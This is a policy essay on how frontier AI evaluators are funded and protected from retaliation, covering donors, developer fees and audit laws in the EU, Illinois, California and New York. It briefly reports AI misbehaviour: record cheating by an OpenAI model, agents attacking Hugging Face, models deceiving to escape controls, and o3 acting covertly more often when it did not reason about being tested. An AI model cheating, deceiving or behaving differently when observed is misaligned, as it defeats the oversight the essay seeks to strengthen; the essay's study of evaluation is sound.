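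Frontier developers have set out their own view of good practice through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessors can confirm safety claims, add to a company's expertise and provide methodological independence. It also describes how assessments can support a developer's own checks of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. But it recommends them "where appropriate," whereas the evaluators' letter calls on every frontier developer to embed evaluators and let them examine serious incidents and company practices. Under the Forum's approach, a company that didn't want a critic back could say that an outside assessment wasn't appropriate this time.

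OpenAI doesn't reject common terms altogether. In a November statement quoted by Mowshowitz, it said it had developed its procedures with input from the assessors and was publishing them to advance discussion about norms.

A pledge could meet some of the developers' objections by letting other evaluators step in when a developer had a legitimate reason to end access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends agreeing on access rights before a review begins and suggests terms for revoking access. If the contract listed leaks as a ground for removal and the developer could show that one had occurred, other evaluators could replace the one removed. But someone both sides trusted would have to review the confidential evidence, and might have only days to do so before a launch.

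Financial auditors have a less drastic practice. Under US auditing standards, a company's prospective auditor must ask the previous one about disagreements with management and the reasons for the change. The conversation requires the company's permission, and if the company refuses, the prospective auditor must consider what the refusal implies before taking the job.

AI evaluators could adopt something similar without boycotting anyone. Before replacing a colleague, an evaluator would ask which questions the colleague had left unanswered, and publish whether the developer had let the two of them talk. The developer could still drop a critic and get its second review. But the replacement would start with the critic's list of problems, so the developer would have less to gain by changing evaluators.

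## Can funders make losing access affordable?

An evaluator that loses access to a developer's unreleased models may also lose income, staff and standing. Donors can replace the income, and with enough money the evaluator can keep its staff and earn respect for other work, but only the developer can supply its unreleased models. In the decision model, the organization's own loss was enough to make it withhold a worthwhile warning. Funders can remove that loss, but they can't restore the value of the evaluations the organization would miss.

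### Who pays evaluators

| Source | Example | Who could cut it off after a critical report |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | METR and Epoch AI | Donors, if they value access or own shares in the developer |
| Government money | METR's small contract with the European AI Office | Officials or ministers |
| Investment | Vals AI, a startup that tests how well models do industry-specific tasks | Investors, if criticism drives away customers |
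| Developer fees | Accenture's work at Anthropic | The developer under review |
| Free model use | METR's investigation at OpenAI | The developer under review |

Developer fees carry the most obvious risk. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, says an evaluator that needs steady work from AI companies has a reason to produce favorable assessments. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight such evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favor.

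Still, there is a fair argument that developers should bear most of the cost of checking advanced models, because they stand to gain the most from them. Thurnherr and colleagues separate the question of who should pay from the question of who should do the checking. They favor a larger government role where the risks are high and both companies and outside evaluators have the wrong incentives. Government work costs the public more, though, and can be slow. Grants to outside groups leave more room for experiments but give the public less control over quality.

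### METR's finances

METR could probably survive a break with any one developer. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC, which cited METR's tax filing. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years.

Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile of METR's finances, lists a 2025 operating budget of around $8.2 million. At that rate, $71 million would last more than eight years. But METR has been hiring, and its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that AI companies' "skyrocketing" pay makes fundraising a limit on hiring. If METR's costs have tripled, the money would last just under three years, which would still give it time to adjust.

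The sources of the money are harder to trace. METR thanks a long list of supporters, including several foundations, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI, but the list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether METR depends heavily on one donor. Its first large-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, which is housed at TED. Impala lists three organizations that gave METR grants in 2024. If its other figures (a largest grant of $4.5 million and a median of $184,000) describe those same three grants, the grants total less than $5 million of that year's $13.6 million. Two of the three organizations, Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, pass on other people's money, so their names don't reveal who decided to support METR.

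METR takes no money from AI companies, so a developer can't threaten its income directly, but it can withdraw free model use. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth in their investigation at OpenAI, which equals about 3 percent of METR's 2024 contributions and less than 0.6 percent of the new commitments. Ten such investigations a year would cost about $4 million, which METR could now probably afford. But METR doesn't publish a total for the free use it gets, and a smaller evaluator might not be able to pay for even one investigation.

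Nor would METR's money have bought what it needed most at OpenAI, which was the agents' transcripts. OpenAI doesn't sell those.

Working unpaid doesn't guarantee an evaluator control over its text. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, according to Tom's Guide. METR approved the final wording. Donations let METR refuse an edit without losing a fee, but if it refuses, it still might not be invited to test the next model.

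### Why Anthropic pays Accenture

Anthropic took the opposite approach with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, which it pays directly. Under Anthropic and Accenture's commercial partnership, Accenture would train 30,000 consultants to promote the use of Claude (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). The two companies would also invest together in a center inside Accenture that designs Claude products for customers (announcement on Business Wire). By September 2026, Accenture was the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

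A harsh report could cost Accenture its evaluation fees. It could also scare customers away from a product that Accenture's consultants are trained to promote, which would hurt Accenture even if Anthropic took the criticism well.

Anthropic and Accenture have a reasonable case for their agreement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic is paying because it considers the work important and urgent, but it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It also says that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help in testing. The agreement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic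 plans to use different funding arrangements for different evaluators until better systems exist.

Accenture had a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI, announced a few days before the one with Anthropic. This makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it would have much the same conflict if it evaluated OpenAI.

Urgency explains why Anthropic is paying an evaluator itself. It doesn't fully explain why Anthropic chose a business partner, although few firms could supply as many people as quickly. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that in October Anthropic set four conditions for outside evaluators, including financial and operational independence from the developer. Accenture doesn't seem to meet that condition, unless Anthropic means only that Faculty's evaluators work separately from Accenture's sales staff.

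A pooled fund would be an improvement. Developers would pay into it, and somebody else would choose and pay the evaluators, so no developer could save money or punish a critic by canceling a contract. Only small versions exist, such as the fund of just over $10 million for safety research that leading developers and several philanthropists set up in 2023. Even a large fund couldn't make a developer give access to the chosen evaluators, and neither could legally required fees unless the law also required access.

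### Investors and developer grants

Investment can sustain an evaluator without donations or developer fees. CNBC reported that Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 that year. Its investors will presumably want a return. Businesses choosing between models will pay for frank results, so if they are most of Vals's customers, its investors have little reason to object to criticism of developers. But Vals has the same problem as an evaluator that depends on developer fees if most of its customers are developers. An investor can also be a developer, as Anthropic was when it invested in Goodfire.

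An evaluator that gets most of its money from donors can still sign a bad contract with a developer. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) describes Epoch AI as a nonprofit "primarily funded by Open Philanthropy," but Epoch AI agreed to keep OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath secret. Open Philanthropy might have protected Epoch AI from those terms if it had asked to see them.

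Developers can also fund work that is published openly. Anthropic has offered $5 million in grants for independent research on how AI affects its users' wellbeing. Recipients get money, model access and technical help, and they publish their evaluations as open-source projects. This arrangement works well for building tests, which are usually less threatening to a developer than a report that its newest model failed one. A recipient that wanted to publish such a report would depend on the same company for both money and access.

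### Backing that would survive a break

Funders could do more than write larger checks. The table compares five kinds of backing with the closest public examples.

| Backing | Closest existing example | What is still only an idea |
|---|---|---|
| Multiyear grants that survive a loss of access | Epoch AI's $22.7 million in general support; METR's $71 million in commitments | A public promise that the money will continue if a developer drops the evaluator |
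| Reserves | METR's commitments, which are several times its 2025 budget | A reserve for income or model use that an evaluator loses after criticism |
| Legal defense | No public example | A fund that pays for lawyers before and after publication |
| Testing after release | METR's evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen; Epoch AI's $600,000 compute budget | Steady funding for independent tests of every major model |
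| Publication conditions | Anthropic's wellbeing grants | Grants only for evaluators whose contracts with developers let them publish |

General support is especially useful because an evaluator that loses access can use it to keep the same team and study released models instead. A grant to test a developer's next model may lapse if the developer won't provide the model. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, its $22.7 million came from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, in October 2026. METR also gets some unrestricted money, including gifts made through the donation site every.org, according to METR's *Why donate?* In what it has published about the $71 million, METR doesn't say whether donors could withdraw if it lost access.

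A shared reserve might be fairly cheap. Suppose ten small evaluators each earn $2 million a year from developers, and a funder promises to replace two years of that income if a developer cuts it off. If each evaluator has a 5 percent chance of losing its income in a given year, the expected cost is

10 × 0.05 × $4 million = $2 million a year.

The 5 percent is only a guess. A developer could also drop three of the evaluators at once, which would cost the funder $12 million. Still, these sums are small compared with what METR raised in six months.

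For a funder, deciding when to pay would be harder than finding the money. A developer that drops a critic can always give another reason, and the evaluator could spend years trying to prove retaliation. The funder would do better to pay whenever access ended, unless the evaluator had leaked secrets or broken its contract. It would occasionally support an evaluator that had lost access because of poor work, but capping support at two years would limit the waste.

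Legal help would matter most to evaluators that can't afford a dispute over confidential information. Defending such a case could use up a small nonprofit's funds even if the developer lost. Lawyers might be even more useful before an evaluator signs an access agreement, when they could spot a clause that lets the developer block a report. They couldn't do much for an evaluator that had knowingly published a trade secret.

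For testing after release, the main costs are staff and model use. Epoch AI got its $600,000 compute budget from Coefficient Giving in July 2026, so at least one funder already pays for computing separately. That budget would cover model use for one and a half investigations like METR's at OpenAI. A funder could also pay for work that needs no developer's permission, such as METR's randomized trial of whether AI tools make programmers faster. An evaluator that lost access could survive and stay useful this way, but neither kind of work would tell the public much about how a company uses a model before launch.

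Under a publication condition, an evaluator would lose its grant if it let a developer approve its report, and it could say so when a developer asked for that right. The developer may then concede, particularly if other funders impose the same condition. But it may instead refuse access, and the public would not learn what a restricted evaluation would have revealed. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval and still produced the finding about record levels of cheating, so a strict condition might have prevented a useful report. Funders could allow exceptions for short pilots, provided the evaluator published the terms.

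### What funders want

All of this assumes funders would keep supporting an evaluator that lost access. They may not want to, because access is one of the easiest achievements to show them. METR's progress report for March to June 2026, addressed to the people supporting its work, stresses METR's "unprecedented access" to models and information at four companies. METR had good reason to be proud of that access, and the report also covers its findings at length. But a donor who learns to value access may see losing it as a failure, even if METR lost it by publishing something important.

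A grant's purpose can have the same effect. When METR received its Audacious Project money, it planned to develop tests of AI agents and help companies and governments run them, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). A company that has fallen out with METR won't want its help. Funders could avoid penalizing such a break by judging evaluators on the questions they answered and counting a refused access request as a result worth publishing.

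Some funders also have a financial stake in developers. In September 2026, Substack author Kevin Bass claimed that METR relied on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose Anthropic shares help support AI safety groups. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without verifying it. Bass said the money came through Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, and through Coefficient Giving. METR's public list of supporters includes neither organization, but it also mentions "many others."

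Moskovitz said his Anthropic shares were entirely in his and his wife's foundation, with "no personal benefit" to them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares hadn't literally gone to his organization. Forbes estimated the donated holding at up to 0.8 percent of Anthropic, or up to about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. At the top of that range, a report that lowered Anthropic's value by 1 percent would cost the foundation about $77 million, more than METR's donors had committed in six months. The foundation would have less to give away and Moskovitz himself would lose nothing, but the people who run a foundation can care about its budget too.

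Epoch AI's link to this money is better documented than METR's. Epoch AI's own list of funders shows more than $34 million from Coefficient Giving since March 2025, and Good Ventures is Coefficient Giving's founding partner. There is no public evidence that this funding has affected Epoch AI's results.

METR also has some documented ties to Anthropic's investors. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and it has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, in which Schmidt also invested. People who worry about AI have funded both safety research and a developer that promised to be careful, so an evaluator that refused money from all of them would have far fewer donors.

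Such ties would give METR a reason to go easy on Anthropic, but not on OpenAI. METR's most damaging report was about OpenAI, which might look like favoritism, but it was OpenAI's agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR has also publicly disputed part of an Anthropic risk report.

Personal relationships are harder to measure than shareholdings. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) praises METR's candor but argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. An evaluator with such ties may hesitate to criticize a friend's employer even if their organization has years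 of funding.

METR's safeguards are stricter than they used to be. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company. Some of those employees have valuable shares and care about AI safety, so the ban probably costs METR a good deal of money. METR also promises that if it can't remove a conflict of interest, it will disclose the conflict in the affected assessment.

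METR tells donors that the ban covers employees, but doesn't mention investors. METR could close part of that gap by publishing and capping the share of its income that comes from people or foundations with large holdings in a developer. A funder with such holdings could let someone with no stake in the developer decide whether to renew METR's grant.

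## Can the law make access independent of goodwill?

Donors can pay an evaluator's staff after a developer shuts it out, but only a law can make the developer let someone in. An access mandate is a legal duty on developers to let an outside body examine their models or practices. How well one protects a critic depends on four questions:

- Must the developer admit anyone?
- Who chooses that body?
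- Who pays it?
- Can the developer drop it after an unfavorable finding?

A law can require an audit but let the developer choose the auditor. Suppose every developer must hire an independent auditor each year. Auditor A publishes a harsh report in the first year, and the developer hires B in the second. The developer has obeyed the law both times, and B has seen A lose the work after a harsh report. The requirement still helps, because the developer can't respond to A's report by ending audits. But it also draws new firms into the business, which makes A easier to replace.

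The decision model represents this with q, the added chance that an evaluator loses access because it speaks out. A law that only requires the developer to hire an evaluator may leave q at 0.5, so a warning would still have to be worth more than 2. If the law also stopped the developer from dropping A, and that cut q to 0.1, the threshold would fall to 0.1 × 1 × 4 = 0.4.

### What the European Commission can demand

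Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them.

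The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June. On paper, this arrangement is the best protection available to a critic, because the developer doesn't choose or pay the experts and can't dismiss them.

However, the Commission can use Article 92 only to check compliance when a developer's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Act doesn't tie these evaluations to a model's launch, and developers still control ordinary pre-release testing. The Commission also has to protect confidential information and has no duty to publish what its experts find. It can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, so an expert's private warning could have real consequences, but the public might never hear about it.

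The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers more of that testing. It is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets its duties under the Act. Developers that sign promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models as part of their pre-release risk assessment. They may skip this if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they looked early for evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. The developer still chooses the evaluator and can switch to a different one for its next model.

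The Code is better for critics after a model is released. Developers that sign it promise free access to outside evaluators studying a released model, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings. The evaluators must meet conditions such as respecting users' private data and following the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under that procedure, the developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

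This comes close to the safe harbor that researchers asked for in 2024. But a developer could still punish a critic, without suing it or closing its account, by leaving it out of the tests on the next unreleased model. The promise doesn't clearly cover that.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on July 7, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Of the three states with laws on frontier AI, Illinois is the only one that requires an outside audit.

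Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028. The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result.

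The Illinois law requires the developer to publish the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it, even if the report is damning. The developer can redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. SecureBio has no comparable guarantee and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its current review.

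The protection is much weaker once the audit is over. The developer picks and pays the auditor, and nothing in the audit section stops it from hiring a different one the next year. The rule on fees prevents a developer from paying less for an unfavorable report, but not from giving the next contract to a friendlier firm. The law's definitions also don't cover "financial interest," so it isn't clear whether a joint business with Anthropic would disqualify Accenture.

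The audit also differs considerably from METR's and Apollo's work. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports, and assesses its internal controls. It doesn't have to test a model, and its yearly report may arrive months after a launch. The separate duty to report serious incidents may not cover a finding that would alarm Apollo. A developer has to report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to bring it out. The exception is sensible, because otherwise every successful test would count as an incident, but it means the state may not hear about a worrying test result before release.

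The law requires a large developer to comply with its own published safety framework, which must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. This requirement might do more for pre-release testing than the audit. If a developer's framework said that METR would test every new model before release, dropping METR would seem to break the law unless the developer changed the framework first. It would then have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers will probably avoid this constraint by writing vaguer frameworks.

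Latham & Watkins put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. $3 million is less than 0.6 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company the audit rule covers.

### California and New York

In September 2026, California instead enacted two laws about the quality of auditors, neither of which requires developers to hire one. The first gives a state agency until January 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in AI risk. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly leaves developers free to operate without one. An organization can accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must develop procedures for suspending organizations over conflicts of interest, among other things.

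The law gives developers one reason to seek an assessment. If somebody sues over harm caused by a model, a court can consider that an audit took place, though the audit doesn't decide the case. Earlier drafts, which appear in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), went much further. One gave certified developers a defense against liability. A later one instead presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing could show otherwise. Such protection would have made certification very valuable and given developers a strong incentive to look for a lenient certifier. But certifiers could also have withdrawn a model's certification, a sanction that a critic doesn't have under the final law.

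The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors can audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has stricter independence rules than the Illinois law. Individual auditors can't seek or negotiate a job with the company during the audit, and a former employee who was responsible for the subject of the audit has to wait 12 months before auditing it. The report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's access, which would reveal a developer's refusals to anyone who reads it, but the auditor only has to give the report to the company.

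The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, described the registry as preparation for a possible future audit requirement. If California adds one, it will already have a list of auditors and some rules for them. Until then, developers can ignore both laws unless another law requires them to be audited.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found the act's definitions and enforcement nearly identical to those in Illinois's law and California's earlier frontier AI law. But New York, like California, doesn't require a third-party audit, so a developer can comply with the act without giving any evaluator access.

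| Law or code | Must the developer admit someone? | Who chooses? | Who pays? | Can the developer drop a critic? | Access before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Yes, if the Commission demands it | The Commission | The Commission | No | Not routinely |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Yes, with exceptions | The developer | Left open, though access after release is free | Yes, for tests on the next model | Yes |
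| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Yes, by hiring another auditor the next year | Not required |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer, if it wants or needs an audit | The developer may pay | Yes | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | No | The developer | Left open | Yes | Not required |

None of these combines a guarantee of access before release with an evaluator that the developer can't replace.

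### Federal proposals

The White House accord, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, leaves all four questions to developers. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A signatory that drops a critical evaluator can keep its promise by hiring another firm, and one that hires nobody faces only political embarrassment.

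The FRONTIER Act is the main proposal for audits in Congress. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced it, says the bill would require independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) states its purpose as federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. On July 23, 2026, the House referred the bill to two committees, and LegiScan showed no further action by early September.

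The bill would also create a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting, to avoid a patchwork of state rules. If that standard lets developers pick and replace their own auditors, states may be unable to require more independence. A federal rule that assigned auditors would instead close the Illinois gap across the country. Illinois will let developers comply with a designated federal standard in place of its own, provided that the audits are at least substantially equivalent.

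Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a more drastic system. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have no say in who ran the program, so the power to exclude a critic would pass from them to the government.

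### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat required certain plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, much as developers will in Illinois.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with the regulator. They randomly placed 233 of 473 plants in a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had several parts:

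- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59 percent did. Many of their readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favorable report.

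Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. This suggests that the old system didn't just attract dishonest people, since the same firms behaved differently depending on who hired them and whether anyone checked.

The experiment can't show which reform was responsible, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Back-checks may have produced most of the improvement, in which case assigning auditors at random without checking their work would achieve little. The central pool may also have been enough by itself. To separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, the researchers would have had to test all eight combinations, with only about 59 plants in each. A legislature that adopts only the cheapest reform therefore shouldn't expect the same 80 percent improvement.

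### What would not carry over to AI

Back-checks work well for pollution because a second team can measure the same chimney against the same legal limit. AI has few such limits. A second team could rerun METR's tests to find out whether a model cheats as often as METR reported, but rerunning them wouldn't show whether the cheating makes the model too dangerous to release, since experts disagree about that. Models also change quickly, so the second team would need access to the same version.

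Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and auditors who could mostly do one another's work, whereas AI has a handful of frontier developers, and its evaluators specialize. If SecureBio is the only available group that can run a particular biological test, a random draw will always select SecureBio. Random assignment would be more useful if several groups could run each kind of test.

AI evaluators also don't seem to have the problem that Gujarat's auditors had, since nobody has shown that METR or Apollo invented a passing result. The documented problems are that developers restrict the scope of evaluations and redact evidence, and that evaluators soften their wording. Central payment wouldn't fix restricted scope unless the body that assigned the evaluator also set the questions. It would change Accenture's position a great deal but barely change METR's, because METR already takes no money from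 developers.

The regulator in Gujarat already had legal power over the plants and received the audit reports. An AI law would need to give a regulator similar power over developers, as well as create the assignment system, or a developer could turn the assigned evaluator away.

### Ways to protect an assigned evaluator

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors. It also recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the profession. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US-listed companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its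 standards.

Accreditation protects better against lenient auditing than against retaliation by developers. An auditor that might lose its accreditation has a reason to resist pressure from a developer, but accreditation doesn't stop the developer from dropping an honest auditor. Standard terms would need to cover renewal and dismissal as well as the conduct of the audit.

Financial law offers two models for protecting access. EU law allows a company to dismiss its statutory auditor only on proper grounds, which don't include disagreements over accounting treatment or audit procedures. In the United States, a listed company that changes its auditor has to disclose the change within four business days, along with any recent disagreements. The departing auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with what the company disclosed. Applied to AI, the EU rule would protect an evaluator during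 its term, and the US rule would make a quiet dismissal much harder. Neither would guarantee reappointment, so a long fixed term would help.

A stronger design would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. A public body could keep a list of qualified evaluators for each kind of risk, and developers would notify that body well before a planned release. The body would draw an evaluator at random from those without a conflict of interest and pay it from a levy on all developers. The developer could object because of a past leak or a conflict of interest, but not because it disliked an earlier report.

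If the pool of evaluators is small, a rule that allows a developer even one unexplained objection lets it shut out a critic. Suppose three groups can test for biological risks, and each developer can reject one of them before each draw. A developer could reject its harshest critic every time, and the evaluator would be drawn from the other two.

None of this determines how much access an evaluator gets once a developer lets it in. Apollo Research makes a good proposal for that in its case for deeper access. A developer would have to give outside evaluators access functionally equivalent to what its own evaluators used, unless it could show that the outside evaluators didn't need it or that an alternative would work as well. Evaluators then wouldn't have to negotiate for each kind of access.

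Apollo's evidence suggests that the form of access can change the result. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of the model o3. When they removed the passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 percent to 24.2 percent. An evaluator that could only send prompts and read answers couldn't have run that experiment, and might have reported the lower figure in good faith.

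Apollo stands to benefit from such a rule because its work requires deeper access. The rule also has a loophole, because a developer that gives its own safety team little access would have to give outsiders little. Apollo partly closes it by proposing a minimum that includes access to the model's raw chain of thought and activations, the right to fine-tune the model, and a version with weaker safeguards. EU guidelines could define "state of the art" access in these terms, and governments could write them into their contracts for buying AI. But Apollo's proposal doesn't settle who chooses the evaluator, so it would work best combined with an assignment rule.

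### Secrets and scarce experts

Developers will object that an assigned evaluator could leak their trade secrets. This objection is weaker when developers choose their evaluators, as they do now, because they can avoid people they don't trust. The Illinois law addresses it by letting developers require auditors to review documents on the premises, and limit note-taking and copying. Apollo suggests isolated environments for tests that involve a model's internals. These measures are inconvenient, but they protect secrets without giving the developer a say in the auditor's conclusions.

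Redaction is harder to settle. In Illinois, the developer makes its own redactions, and even state officials who ask for the report initially get a redacted copy. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with the full report could at least tell whether the developer had removed secret information or just embarrassing information.

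The shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI couldn't block a release under the framework, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to evaluate every frontier model on time.

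Suppose CAISI could complete four evaluations in a quarter and developers submitted six models. Under a deadline, two would reach the public without a finished evaluation, and a developer with a worrying model would have a reason to submit it when CAISI was busiest. Without a deadline, an understaffed agency could hold up a safe model for months, and Congress would be unlikely to accept that for long. A possible compromise would let the agency extend the deadline if it publishes a specific concern. That would protect the evaluations that matter most for dissent, but it would also tempt an overworked agency to find a concern in order to get more time.

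A mandate could also overload the few existing experts. If METR had to do routine compliance audits, it would have less time for investigations like the one at OpenAI. Starting with the largest developers, as Illinois does, limits this problem.

### Minimal compliance and political capture

Critics of audit laws worry that developers will do the minimum. In Illinois, the auditor checks the developer's conduct against the law's requirements, including that the developer follow a framework it wrote itself. A developer has more ways to fail with a cautious, detailed framework than with a loose one, so the law might encourage looser promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against audits becoming a "checkbox exercise" and says auditors should be able to set their own criteria. That would make audits more demanding but less predictable, which is a drawback for a company that faces fines.

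Even a minimal audit can help a dissenter. If a developer has to publish a list of its material deviations, outside evaluators can cite that list without breaching their confidentiality agreements. The Illinois law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which should make a developer more careful about claiming that METR has approved a model.

Developers might also shape the rules to suit themselves. MultiState reported that OpenAI has endorsed the emerging framework in California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a de facto national standard. OpenAI may simply want the same rules everywhere, as any national business would. But the framework would also let it keep the right to choose its auditor, so its support isn't evidence that the rules would restrain it.

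If a public body chose the evaluators, the pressure would shift to its officials. The White House reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports, and it could also pressure whoever kept the list of evaluators. Random assignment would prevent an official from picking a lenient evaluator for a favored company, but the official could still keep a critic off the list. Moving the task to a separate oversight board wouldn't remove politics either. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the accounting board that *Frontier AI Auditing* takes as its model, removed the board's chair in 2021.

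The Illinois rule on publication is a useful safeguard, despite the law's other weaknesses. The developer must publish the report, so criticism doesn't need an official's approval to reach the public. If a law combined that duty with random assignment, neither the developer nor a minister could easily suppress the result.
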